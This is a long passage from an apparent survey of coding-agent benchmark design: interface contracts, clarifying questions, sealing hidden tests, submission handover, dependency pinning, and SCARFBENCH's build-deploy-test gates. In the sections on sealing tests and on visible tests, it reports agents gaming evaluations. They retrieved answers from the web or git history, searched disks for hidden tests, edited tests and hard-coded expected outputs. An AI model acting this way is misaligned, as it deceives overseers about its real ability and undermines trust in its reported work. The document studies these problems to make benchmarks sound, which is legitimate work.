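The most direct fix is an explicit interface contract, like the one Yang and colleagues wrote for *Zero2Repo*. A contract makes it fair to fail an agent over a name, but such failures can still happen. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents extend a program in stages, 18% of the failures in the new-feature tests occurred because the hidden tests did not compile. Missing names and other interface mismatches were the most common cause. Yet 44.1% of the missing names were in the current stage's specification, and another 30.5% were in an earlier one.

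A smaller repair is an addendum that supplies only the missing facts, and Ding has published some of these. They keep every test in use, but they change the task, so agents have to attempt it again before anyone can compare old and new scores. They can also look odd. One Django issue is about a date field that crashes when a user enters an enormous year. Returning the user's original input would stop the crash, but the hidden test requires the exact result "0-0-0", so a fair addendum would have to prescribe that string.

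Removing the affected tests requires no new runs, and Ding has also published corrected test lists for this purpose. But removing tests reduces coverage, because a SWE-bench task often has just one test of the new behaviour, and deleting that test means deleting the task. Deleting such tasks may also eliminate much of a benchmark's apparent difficulty, since the top 30 submissions solved, on average, 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged and 88% of the others.

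Loosening a test keeps the task but can go too far. One of Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests for pylint accepts any absolute path that contains the tool's name, so a wrong answer such as `/tmp/pylint` would pass. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, describes a more careful repair. One task required a program to accept a description in one text format, but the test also required a particular way of storing descriptions in another format. The repaired test still checks the first format exactly, and three patches that the old test had rejected now pass.

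A leaderboard can also keep its tests and disclose their faults. Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard publish the hidden requirements its tests assume, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Readers can then see how much the original score depends on the disputed tasks, though this doesn't make that score fair.

### Letting the agent ask

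*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes asking questions part of the task, as developers usually do when they receive a vague request. Agents build 480 programs from short briefs, which average 276 tokens (word fragments), while the full requirements documents average 6,764. An agent may ask 16 questions of a second language model that plays the customer. To keep it from inventing requirements, this model can give only prepared answers, with a standard reply for questions that match none of them. The tests compare only inputs and outputs.

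Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most test cases, 38.2%, and its questions uncovered 69.6% of the hidden details. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the details, 73.7%, but passed slightly fewer cases. No model passed all the test cases for more than 13 of the 480 tasks.

Poor questions were only part of the problem. On a subset of 50 smaller tasks, Peng and colleagues expanded the brief with all the prepared answers before the agent started. Four of the six models still did worse than with the full requirements document, which presents the information in an orderly form. Allowing more questions did not reliably help either. GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of cases with 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. When it was given example tests that it could run immediately, its score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, although it could have obtained the same examples by asking.

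Letting agents ask questions to fill the gap has two drawbacks. The score then depends on the model that answers. When the researchers changed only that model, GLM-5.1's result ranged from 27.4% to 40.7%. It also weakens the duty to state requirements, since an agent can ask only about requirements it suspects exist. A test may then fail because the agent didn't ask a question or because its code is faulty. Peng and colleagues log which details each agent obtained, which helps to tell the two apart.

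### Does a full contract give away the design?

The blog post *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?* argues against complete specifications. Benchmarks give away many implementation details in order to be fair, it says, but an agent that replaced a software developer would have to work these out alone. In its example, GPT-5.2-codex attempted a programming task a few times, and 75% of the runs produced a program that allowed "repository escape", meaning access to files outside the project. Telling the agent to prevent this would have turned the problem into simple instruction following.

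How much a contract reveals about the solution depends on where the tests access the program. For the parking service, the contract consists of a port, a route and a parameter name, none of which helps the agent calculate the price. For the pylint task, it would have to include `get_annotation`, which reveals that the original solution has a separate function for reading type hints. The objection therefore applies strongly to contracts for unit tests, but much less to contracts for tests that use only the program's external interface. Benchmark authors can also remove hints that the tests don't require. The audit for *Longtail-SWE* blanked out such passages in 56 of its 202 task descriptions.

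Tasks can be hard even when their specifications are complete. In *BOBA*, two models failed to solve 20.1% of the tasks in 16 attempts, and a search for test requirements missing from the specification found none in 575 of those tasks. *FeatureArc* examined the first failed check in each of 60 stages. A specification stated the requirement explicitly in 34 cases, and the requirement followed from the specifications in 12 and from the existing code in 14.

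A benchmark can also replace most of the written contract with a working program. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives the agent a program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation. As Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains, the agent has to discover the remaining behaviour by experiment and write its own version. Four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions on such experiments. This method leaves the program's design open and lets the agent observe what the tests require, but it works only when the goal is to reproduce an existing program.

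The objection is still right that if the specification lists every danger, the tests can't show whether the agent would have foreseen them. The standards for what an agent should infer also give different answers in such cases. If most models left the repository escape open, *TestJack*'s rule would classify the requirement as ambiguous. Under Aggarwal and Hu's standard, the answer depends on whether a competent developer could reasonably leave it open, and many would call that a bug. A benchmark author can avoid the dispute by stating the general requirement (for example, that the program must never touch files outside the project) and hiding the particular attacks. The agent then knows the requirement but still has to work out how someone might get around it.

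## Sealing the tests away and rebuilding the submission

Hiding a test takes more than leaving its file out of the agent's workspace. Most benchmarks reuse public projects, so the answer to a task may also be in the project's later history, a newer release of the same package, or a website that hosts the code. The benchmark has to remove or block all of these before the agent starts. After the agent finishes, the grader has to move its work into a clean environment, and every known way of doing this rejects some correct programs.

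### What the agent must not find

The tests and their expected results are the easiest to remove. Yang and colleagues leave them out of the image used to start the agent's container. Their grader adds the tests to a second container after the agent submits its work, and the agent never receives the results.

Later project history is harder to remove. Most projects use Git, which stores successive versions of a project as "commits". To create a task, a benchmark usually copies the whole project and returns it to the commit before the fix, but the later commits remain in the copy, as Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). Even if someone deletes the branch that leads to them, their contents stay on disk until Git purges them, which by default happens only after a grace period. Gui therefore removed the later commits and purged the leftover data.

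Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, goes further. According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, it deletes the entire history, starts a new one with a single commit, and restores the original only for scoring. This is simpler and safer, but it removes the earlier history, which can help a developer understand why the code looks the way it does. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) removed only the later material and let agents read the rest. SWE-bench's own images contained later history until its maintainers removed it, and they did more cleaning in early 2026.

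An agent asked to rebuild a program from scratch could also pass by installing the original package. *Zero2Repo* blocks package installers from installing it and scans the submission for code that imports it. An agent whose work fails the scan gets one chance to correct it, without learning anything about the tests. When the task is to repair an existing project, the risk is a newer version that already contains the fix. Jain describes a task about the data-processing tool jq whose image happened to include a copy of jq that already had the fix. The agent could not reproduce the bug with this copy, concluded that somebody had already fixed it, and went looking for the fix.

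That leaves the internet. Yang and colleagues block the sites that host code, but such a list is hard to complete, because copies of public code exist in many places. In one of Jain's runs, the agent came across a copy of SWE-bench that displayed the hidden tests and the reference solution. Cursor's stricter setup refuses all connections except those to a few package registries, the sites from which installers download libraries. Registries also distribute newer releases of the project under repair, though, and Jain describes the restriction only as a best effort. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *AutoformBench*, a benchmark of mathematical proofs, cut off the network completely for every tool that the agent runs. (The model itself usually runs on its maker's servers, so the agent scaffold still needs a connection to it.)

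No setup can remove what a model remembers from its training. Yang and colleagues replaced the names of projects and authors with neutral ones, but they acknowledge that a model may still recognise a project. They chose their first 11 tasks from famous projects to find out whether agents could rebuild software the agents had probably seen.

### How often agents look for the answer

These precautions are needed because agents use the answers they can find. Jain had a language model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without telling it which runs had passed. The agent had found the published fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the project's later history in 9%. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the answer rather than worked it out.

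Cursor then repeated the benchmark with the history sealed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The 63% overstates how much the leaks inflated Opus 4.8's score. Retrieved answers account for about 55 of its 87 points, but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the answers. Some of those 14 points may also have been earned legitimately, since the restrictions kept the agent from reading documentation online.

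Leaks can also change how models rank. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, Composer 2.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 79.2% to 79.0% in the open environment but trailed it by 3.6 points in the sealed environment.

Ludwig and colleagues separated the effect of network access from the effect of instructions. Three open-weight models attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual three times under each of four conditions. The standard instructions neither allowed nor forbade looking up the solution. The stricter instructions told the agent to work only from the project it had received and not to use the original project's website, later commits, local caches or remembered solutions. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest values among the three models.

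| Conditions | Runs with an attempt to get the answer | Runs in which the attempt helped | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network open, standard instructions | 61–90% | 44–79% | 81–90% |
| Network closed, standard instructions | 59–91% | 24–34% | 71–77% |
| Network open, strict instructions | 10–14% | 4–9% | 73–77% |
| Network closed, strict instructions | 9–14% | 4–9% | 73–79% |

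Closing the network made attempts less successful but no less frequent. Under the strict instructions, it hardly mattered whether the network was open. This is encouraging for anyone who can't seal an environment completely, but it depends on the agent following those instructions, and Ludwig and colleagues warn that instructions cannot replace isolation. Language models identified the attempts, and people who checked a sample agreed with the classification in 88% of cases.

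The successes that remained without a network probably came mostly from memory, because the researchers had already removed the later history. They count reproducing remembered code from the original project as a shortcut. On *DeepSWE*, a benchmark of newly written tasks, the same models tried shortcuts nearly as often, but their attempts helped in only 6% to 17% of runs with the network open. Writing new tasks may therefore be better protection than sealing off old ones, though it costs much more.

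Gui asked whether agents still search when there is nothing to find. The experiment used 20 repair tasks from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents had no access to the network or to later project history, and they could read files but not change them. Nearly all of the eight models searched for the answer at some point. They often began with an honest attempt, then looked for later history, and finally searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. At least one model searched on every task except two trivial ones, which were correcting an email address in a file header and adding a label to an image format.

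These results do not give a rate for ordinary tasks, because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke searching and reports only whether each kind of search occurred in any of three runs. Some searches may also have been innocent, since looking through installed packages is a normal step in repairing a build, as Gui concedes for one task. Unlike Ludwig and colleagues, Gui does not count remembered code as cheating, so the two studies are hard to compare. Gui believes that models picked up the habit of searching in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but the experiment did not examine the models' training.

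Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui used as a baseline, made only one suspicious search, in that same build task. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Jain's figures for the same model suggest otherwise. Perhaps Opus 4.8 looks up answers when the web is available but doesn't search a sealed container for them. The two studies also used different instructions and tasks, and Jain notes that the wording of the instructions affects how often agents try to find answers.

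The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of cheating on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough; for Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs, the confidence interval is 1.2% to 7.8%.

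Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers both tampering with a scorer and harmful shortcuts, such as deleting another team's file to free up disk space. The percentages therefore can't predict how often a model would look for hidden tests, but they suggest that an unsealed benchmark would be unfair to some models, since others would take advantage of a leak far more often.

### The case for visible tests

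Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, point out that in everyday use, programmers don't hide their tests from agents but tell them to keep working until every test passes. Their benchmark, MiniLCB, therefore puts all the tests in the agent's workspace, along with a script that runs them. The instructions say that these are the only tests the user cares about. Five models attempted 100 programming-contest problems in four languages, and the researchers found cheating in only 2 of the 2,000 runs.

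Visible tests suited the study's aim of comparing how much text agents produce in different languages and how they make progress. The researchers ran the tests on every intermediate version, so they could see what agents did with the feedback. One model reached a correct solution, broke it while trying to speed it up, and eventually submitted a broken version.

*IMPOSSIBLEBENCH* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) examines what agents do with visible tests that they cannot pass honestly. It takes tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the specification. For the parking service, such a test might require a 600-minute stay to cost 1,600 cents when the specification caps the charge at 1,500. A second version of each task keeps the correct check and adds a contradictory one, so that no ordinary program can satisfy both. The agent is told to follow the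 specification and to stop and report any faulty test. It can pass only by disobeying these instructions, so the pass rate directly measures cheating.

GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of contest problems with the same kind of error. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote programs that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. On contest problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest.

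The researchers then varied access to the tests on the SWE-bench tasks. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only restored the scores on those tasks and prevented agents from changing the tests, but it did not stop agents from writing programs that treated the test inputs as special cases.

The drop to almost zero is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that cannot see a wrong expected value can hardly produce it. Hiding the tests removed the opportunity to copy such values but may not have changed the agent's inclination to do so. It also removed feedback that helps agents correct mistakes, and details that are in the tests but not in the SWE-bench issues. These losses could explain the lower scores on the original tasks.

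The low figure from Wu and colleagues is consistent with this. Their tests were correct, so an honest program could pass them, and contest problems also produced little cheating in *IMPOSSIBLEBENCH*. Cheating can be much more common under other conditions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told teams of agents that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work.

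Visible tests are therefore reasonable for studying how agents work but risky for measuring whether their programs are correct. A common compromise is to show the agent a few tests as examples and hide the rest. The agent can then check that its program starts and uses the right formats, but it gains little by tailoring the program to the examples.

A check that covers every possible error does not need to be hidden. The tasks in *AutoformBench* are proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel verifies each logical step. The agent may run Lean any number of times, because any proof that the kernel accepts is a proof of the stated theorem. Arnal and colleagues found that, on a panel of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools but only 4 without the two that run Lean. Tests of ordinary software cover only a sample of its behaviour, so passing them does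 not guarantee that the software is correct.

### Four ways to hand over the work

Benchmarks differ in which of the agent's files they keep for grading after the agent stops. SWE-bench keeps a patch and applies it to the original project. *Zero2Repo* copies the whole workspace into a fresh container without building anything. *AutoformBench* puts a few named files into a clean copy of the task. SCARFBENCH rebuilds the application from the source files.

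| Handover | What the grader keeps | What it drops | False passes it prevents | Correct work it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch applied to the original image | Changed lines in the project's text files | Installed libraries, running processes, system settings | Programs that work only because of other changes in the agent's container | A fix that needs a new library, or a patch that omits a necessary file |
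| Workspace copied without a build | The project directory, including compiled files and local libraries | Everything outside the directory, and environment variables | Programs that depend on the agent's system settings or on a website | Correct source code without the compiled program |
| Named files placed in a trusted copy | The solution and its helper files | All other changes | Programs that pass because of altered tests, settings or libraries | Work that requires changes to any other file |
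| Rebuild from source | Source code and the list of dependencies | Compiled files and the agent's own tools | Compiled programs that the submitted source code does not produce | Code that needs different tool versions, or a build whose downloads fail |

A correct submission can pass under one design and fail under another. Suppose an agent writes a correct parking service that uses a small web library. It adds the library to the project's dependency list, but installs it for the whole container rather than inside the project directory. A grader that applies a patch receives the new list without the library, so the service starts only if the grader installs the listed dependencies. A grader that copies the workspace without building it also lacks the library, so the service fails. The third design restores the old list if the list is not among the named files, and the service fails there too.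 A rebuild from source installs the library from the list, so the service passes as long as the download works.

Patches are small and easy to inspect, but they can be incomplete. A patch made with Git's default settings omits the contents of binary files, such as images, and any new files that the agent has not added to Git. If the grader adds its tests after applying the patch, they replace any test files that the agent changed. In its read-only condition, *IMPOSSIBLEBENCH* similarly restored the original tests before scoring.

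The second container in *Zero2Repo* starts from the same image as the agent's, so differences in compiler or tool versions can't cause false failures. Because grading skips the build, a correct program in a compiled language fails if the agent forgot to compile it, and a compiled program can pass even if the source code next to it is out of date. Compiling is part of the task, because the instructions tell the agent which files the build must leave behind. Outdated source code matters to anyone who wants to maintain the program later.

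Yang and colleagues also require the agent to create a marker file when it finishes, and the grader gives no credit without it, even if the program is complete. Of 172 unsuccessful runs, 51 never received a full set of test results, for reasons including time limits and missing submissions. Arjmandi's grader scored whatever code existed when time ran out, so it gave credit to programs that *Zero2Repo* would have rejected. Either rule can be sensible, but a failure under the stricter one may mean only that the agent did not stop in time.

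*AutoformBench* has the most restrictive handover. Each task contains a frozen file with the theorem and its definitions, and an editable copy in which the agent writes the proof. The grader places the editable file and any helper files in a fresh copy of the original workspace. The agent could have weakened the theorem in the editable file, so a program called Comparator checks that the theorem and its definitions match the frozen version and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. A second, independent proof checker then examines the proof.

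This strictness has little downside for proofs, because every legitimate proof fits into those files. It would not work for most software projects. In SCARFBENCH, moving a Java application to another framework requires changing a median of 11 files, and more than 200 in the largest cases. Nobody could list these files in advance, because choosing them is part of the work.

For such tasks a full rebuild makes more sense. Pavuluri and colleagues package each migrated application with a fixed setup for its new framework, using Docker and Maven, a standard build tool for Java. Larger applications start with the databases and message systems they need. All agents' work therefore goes through the same tools, and the program under test is built from the source code a developer would inherit. The disadvantage is that a mistake in the build configuration hides the quality of everything else. Pavuluri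 and colleagues note that a candidate may get most of the migration right and still receive no credit for its behaviour.

### Dependencies and the network

Almost every program uses libraries that other people wrote, and these libraries use further libraries. A project lists the ones it needs directly, and a package manager downloads the rest. The list may not specify an exact version. If the parking service requires "version 2.0 or later" of its web library, a build in March might install version 2.9, and a build in June might install version 3.0, which renames a function the service uses. The June build then fails even though nobody has changed the submission.

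The remedy is to pin dependencies by fixing the exact version of every library, including indirect ones. Package managers usually record these versions in a lock file. Many lock files also contain checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, which reveal whether a download differs from the original. Arnal and colleagues pin both Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib. Pinning matters especially for proofs, because a later version of Mathlib might already contain the theorem the agent has to prove. Yang and colleagues pin each original project to one revision, provide checksums for external files, and release a task only if its environment can be rebuilt from its recipe.

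Pinning settles which version to install, but the download can still fail. The registry may be down, may have withdrawn an old version, or may limit how many files one address can request. The last problem is likely when a benchmark starts hundreds of builds at once. These failures are unrelated to the agent's code, and the same submission might pass an hour later.

An offline cache avoids the problem. The image or a local server holds all the necessary libraries, downloaded in advance, and the grader is disconnected from the internet. Disconnecting it also prevents a submission from fetching an answer while the grader builds or tests it. But a correct program fails if the agent chose a suitable library that is not in the cache. The specification should therefore list the available libraries, or the grader should accept copies of libraries inside the workspace, as *Zero2Repo* does. A grader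 can also download the declared dependencies and disconnect before it runs the tests, although those downloads can still fail.

It is often hard to tell a failed download from a faulty submission. In SCARFBENCH, dependency problems caused between 27% and 79% of the build failures on the smaller applications, depending on the agent, and between 11% and 40% on the larger ones. Most of these were probably the agents' fault, because finding the right libraries for the new framework is part of a migration, and Pavuluri and colleagues excluded temporary and unrelated errors from these figures. A grader that does not distinguish failed downloads from faulty submissions may record an unreachable registry as a compile failure, because the package manager reports in both cases that it could not obtain a library.

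To find out whether the submission caused a build failure, the grader can build the reference solution at the same time and under the same conditions. If that build fails too, the network or the registry is the likely cause, and the grader should repeat the run. If the reference build succeeds, the submission is probably at fault, unless it needs a library that the reference solution does not use. In that case, the grader can request the library separately and check whether the exact version exists and is available.

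## The compile, deploy and test gates

A grader's designer has to decide how much a failed build lowers the agent's score. With gates, the agent loses credit for every later stage, because an application that doesn't build can't start, and one that doesn't start can't pass any tests. SCARFBENCH, published by Pavuluri and colleagues in May 2026, is useful for studying the effects of gates because it reports results at each one.

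Each of the 34 applications has three versions (Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus). A task gives the agent one version and names the framework to move it to, so there are six tasks per application and 204 in all. Twenty-nine of the applications are "focused" ones, small programs such as a shopping cart or a file upload that each exercise one part of the Java stack. The other five are "whole applications", such as DayTrader, which combine many parts. The paper reports 1,331 tests, but the numbers in its list of applications add up to 1,389.

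### From three stages to one score

The grader records three values for each submission:

- compile = 1 if the build succeeds, otherwise 0
- deploy = 1 if the build succeeds and the application starts, otherwise 0
- test score = tests passed ÷ all tests if the application starts, otherwise 0

A task counts as a success only if the test score is exactly 1. Suppose that three agents each migrate an application with 20 tests:

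| Submission | Compile | Deploy | Tests passed | Test score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | not run | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| **Average** | 0.67 | 0.67 | | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The mean test score is 0.63, but the success rate is 1 in 3. Submission B accounts for the whole difference, because its 18 passed tests raise the mean but not the success rate.

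The published results use a slightly different average. Pavuluri and colleagues pool the tests, dividing the total number passed in a group of applications by the number of tests in that group. In the example this gives 38 out of 60, again 0.63. But if A's application had 60 tests instead of 20, the same three programs would have a pooled score of 38 out of 100, or 0.38.

Pooling tests across applications matters in SCARFBENCH because the applications have very different numbers of tests. The five whole applications have 148 tests on Quarkus, of which RealWorld, a blogging service, has 62 and the coffee shop application has 9. An agent that perfectly migrated only RealWorld would score 42%, compared with 6% for only the coffee shop.

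### What opens each gate

The first gate, "compile", covers more than compiling. The agent's code passes if the container image for the target framework builds from the source code and its list of dependencies. The build includes downloading libraries, running build plugins and packaging the result, and any of these steps can fail even if the compiler accepts every line. For a Python service, which needs no compiler, the gate would consist mostly of installing the libraries.

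An application passes the deploy gate if it starts within a time limit and gives a readiness signal. The signal is necessary because a Java application may need many seconds to load its settings and connect to its database, and tests sent before then would fail even if the code were correct. A grader can look for a line in the log, check whether a port is open, or send a request and wait for a valid response. Only a valid response shows that the tests will reach the application. For example, the parking service could write "started" to its log while listening on the wrong port. The paper mentions only "the expected readiness signal" and doesn't specify which kind the grader uses.

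Some whole applications need databases and message systems, which the grader starts with Docker Compose, a tool that runs several containers together and connects them. This adds new ways to fail. For example, an application that looks for its database at "localhost" won't find it, because inside a container that address refers to the container itself, and the database is running in a different one. One log in the paper records a refused connection to a localhost address.

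Many applications compile but don't start. All three frameworks use dependency injection, in which a programmer declares which components a part of the program needs, and the framework creates and connects them. Spring connects the components at startup, so compiling doesn't detect a missing one. Quarkus does much of this work during the build, so the same mistake can be a deploy failure in Spring and a compile failure in Quarkus. This may be one reason why 28% of the migrations to Quarkus failed to compile, compared with 13% of those to Spring.

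The grader also records the first stage that failed, which helps a developer decide where to start looking. This is only a rough diagnosis, because the recorded stage depends on the framework, as with the missing component, and the record doesn't cover faults in later stages. A developer who repairs the build may find that the application doesn't start either.

### The results at each gate

Five agents attempted the tasks twice, first with a single general prompt and then with added "skills", written guides that list corresponding libraries, settings and code patterns for one migration direction, such as Spring to Quarkus. The table shows the results with skills. The compile and deploy columns give shares of applications, and the test columns give shares of pooled tests.

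| Agent | Focused: compile | Focused: deploy | Focused: tests | Whole: compile | Whole: deploy | Whole: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 28% | 7% | 87% | 40% | 12% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 61% | 15% | 53% | 7% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 79% | 52% | 14% | 27% | 10% | 2% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.1 | 72% | 52% | 14% | 57% | 7% | 0% |
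| Qwen CLI with Qwen3.5-397B | 74% | 36% | 11% | 50% | 10% | 3% |

Claude Code's reported compile rates of 93% for the focused applications and 87% for the whole ones are doubtful, because the paper's results for each of the six directions average 69% and 63%. Claude Code's deploy and test figures do match the averages across the six directions.

An agent that gets more applications to compile doesn't necessarily produce better ones. With skills, Claude Code's compile rate on the focused applications rose from 47% to 93% (the other table gives 69%), but the share of tests passed fell from 12% to 7%. The instructions may have contributed to this, because the general prompt required agents to build a container, run it and test the application inside it, whereas the short prompt used with the skills required them only to attempt compilation.

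Gemini CLI had the best result of the five agents on the focused applications, 15.3% before rounding. Only one migration in roughly 2,000 attempts by all the agents passed its complete test suite. Gemini CLI's passed tests were spread over the 106 or so applications that started, which passed about a quarter of their tests on average. If those passed tests had all belonged to complete migrations, they would have made up about 27 of its 174 focused tasks. Under the success rate, all but one of the partly working applications count the same as an empty directory.

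The pass rate also varied with the target framework. The paper reports 2% for migrations to Jakarta EE, 12% for Spring and 14% for Quarkus. These must be shares of tests, because only one migration passed everything, but the paper describes them as shares of migrations.

All these models date from early 2026, so current agents would probably do better. *IBM and Kaggle launch leaderboard for Java framework migration* (McGinn, Pavuluri and colleagues) announced a public ranking, but the scores IBM published with the benchmark cover only the five agents above.

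### Port 9080 and other doubtful failures

To find out why migrations failed, experts studied failed runs and drew up 13 categories. Two language models then assigned a category to each failure, and the experts settled disagreements. The models' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though nobody measured how well their labels matched human ones. The next table covers the focused applications, and each range runs from the lowest agent's share to the highest.

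| Gate | What went wrong | Share of failures at that gate |
|---|---|---|
| Compile | The build could not obtain a library | 27–79% |
| Compile | The compiler rejected the code | 1–48% |
| Compile | A build plugin was missing or crashed | 16–23% |
| Compile | The project's files or modules were in the wrong place | 4–9% |
| Deploy | Settings were wrong, or startup failed without a clearer cause | 22–50% |
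| Deploy | The package lacked a necessary file | 14–40% |
| Deploy | A service was unreachable, or the start took too long | 4–40% |
| Deploy | The application crashed before it was ready | 4–21% |
| Deploy | Components, classes or the database failed to load or connect | 4–17% |
| Test | The tests could not reach the application or read its answers | 33–62% |
| Test | A page or route was missing | 15–37% |
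| Test | A response had the wrong status or content | 19–25% |
| Test | The server reported an internal error | 0–10% |

In the most common test failure, the tests can't reach the application, which is surprising because it had already passed the deploy gate. One cause is the port number. The Jakarta EE versions run on a server called Liberty, which listens on port 9080, and agents sometimes keep that port even though the tests contact port 8080. Pavuluri and colleagues call this the dominant bug among the deploy failures caused by settings and also list it among the test failures, so some applications on the wrong port must have given the readiness signal.

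Whether this is the agents' fault depends on whether they knew the port, and the paper doesn't say if anyone told them. The prompts it quotes don't include it. According to IBM's *Quickstart Guide*, the software that launches an agent passes it a working directory and the names of the two frameworks. The skills included a file about settings, which may have included the port. Without that information, keeping port 9080 is a reasonable choice, because programs that already use the application would still find it there. SCARFBENCH requires a migrated application to keep its old page addresses for a similar reason.

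The port may have affected far more results than the paper suggests. The following figures are averages over the five agents on the focused applications, calculated from the paper's results for each direction:

| Direction | Applications that started | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Between Spring and Quarkus, with skills | 61% | 31% |
| From Jakarta EE, with skills | 43% | 3% |
| From Jakarta EE, without skills | 17% | 8% |
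| To Jakarta EE, with skills | 33% | 3% |

With skills, many more of the applications that came from Jakarta EE started, but they passed fewer tests. Ordinary programming mistakes are unlikely to produce this pattern. A wrong port would, because the application starts normally and then fails every test. Migrations to Jakarta EE could have the same problem, because Liberty uses port 9080 by default. This is a guess, since the tables don't show how many applications listened on the wrong port, but rerunning the tests on port 9080 could check it.

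The time limit is another source of doubt. In one of the published logs, the grader timed out after 90 seconds while Liberty was still installing its own components. According to IBM's *Scarf Benchmark* (2026), the page from which users download the applications, each application has started with its framework's own run command since March. Liberty's command can install missing components first, so a slow download can use up the time meant for starting the application.

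Claude Code's results fit this explanation. With skills, it built about 34 focused applications for Jakarta EE, and none started, although Gemini CLI got two thirds of its applications to start in the same directions. A shared cause seems more likely than 34 separate mistakes. Unreachable services and slow starts also made up 40% of Claude Code's deploy failures on the focused applications, compared with 4% to 16% for the other agents. The experts' versions started within the limit when they entered the benchmark, but a start that takes 60 seconds on a lightly loaded machine can take much longer when many builds share its network connection. A safer limit would be several times the reference solution's starting time under the same load.

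In another log, the build command includes a module called `roster-ear`, which the agent had removed when it simplified the project. The grader rejected a legitimate change if it supplied that command, but the failure was correct if the agent had left the command in its own build file.

The Jakarta EE version of PetClinic, an application for veterinary practices, comes from a different project than the Spring and Quarkus versions. It stores details they lack, such as email addresses and postcodes, and has 36 tests, while they have 13 each. An agent that starts from the Spring version can't know about the extra details, so a faithful migration would fail any test that depended on them. Pavuluri and colleagues regard the versions as equivalent only within the interface that the tests cover, which may not include these details.

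The grader also wrongly marked some runs as failed. Pavuluri and colleagues excluded these from the failure analysis, along with runs in which the model's service broke down before the agent produced anything. They don't report how many of these runs there were, or whether anyone corrected the scores. If the startup record is missing or the test output is blank, the submission counts as having passed no tests. Only one of roughly 2,000 attempts succeeded completely, so correcting two or three wrongly failed migrations could triple or quadruple the success rate.

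Most of these doubts would be easy to remove. The specification can state the port, the start command and the time limit, and the readiness check can send a request to the same address as the tests. An application on port 9080 would then fail at the deploy gate, where the cause is easier to see, and the agent would have known the requirements in advance.

### A second gate on another operating system

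Passing the tests in one environment may not be enough. *OS-BENCH* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can make Windows programs also work on Linux, or the reverse. Its 140 tasks come from 111 open-source projects in C, C++, C#, Go and Rust. To create each task, the researchers removed the code that only one of the two systems uses, and the agent has to restore support for that system.

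The first stage builds the patched program on the target system and runs the tests there, including fail-to-pass tests for the missing functions and pass-to-pass tests for the rest. The second stage applies the same patch on the source system, where the program already worked. Every required test must pass in both stages, with no partial score. A compile failure, a timeout or a missing result counts as a failure.

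The second stage is necessary because many programs contain code that the compiler includes only on Windows or only on Linux. An agent that breaks Windows-only code can still pass every test on Linux.

This second gate more than halved the best first-gate result on tasks that target Linux. Claude Code with GPT-5.6-Sol passed the first gate on 50 of these 91 tasks, but only 22 of the patches also passed on Windows. On the 49 tasks that target Windows, GPT-5.6-Sol fell only from 13 to 10. The best agents passed both gates on 26.4% of the Linux tasks and 20.4% of the Windows tasks. The second gate can also change rankings. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the OpenHands scaffold beat Claude Code by 42 tasks to 38 on Linux alone, but lost 16 to 15 when patches had to pass on both systems.

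It may be unfair to fail some of the lost patches. According to the task instruction, the project "was first developed on" one system and must now move to the other, and the goal is to pass all the tests on the target. The instruction doesn't mention keeping the program working on the old system, and the agents couldn't run the old system's tests because they worked only on the new one. Most developers would probably avoid breaking the old version, but "migrate" can also mean abandoning it.

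Jin and colleagues also do not explain why the 28 lost patches lack a confirmed pass on the source system. Results were also missing at the first stage, where only 35 of the 41 patches that did not pass have a recorded test failure. The other six had incomplete or missing evaluations.

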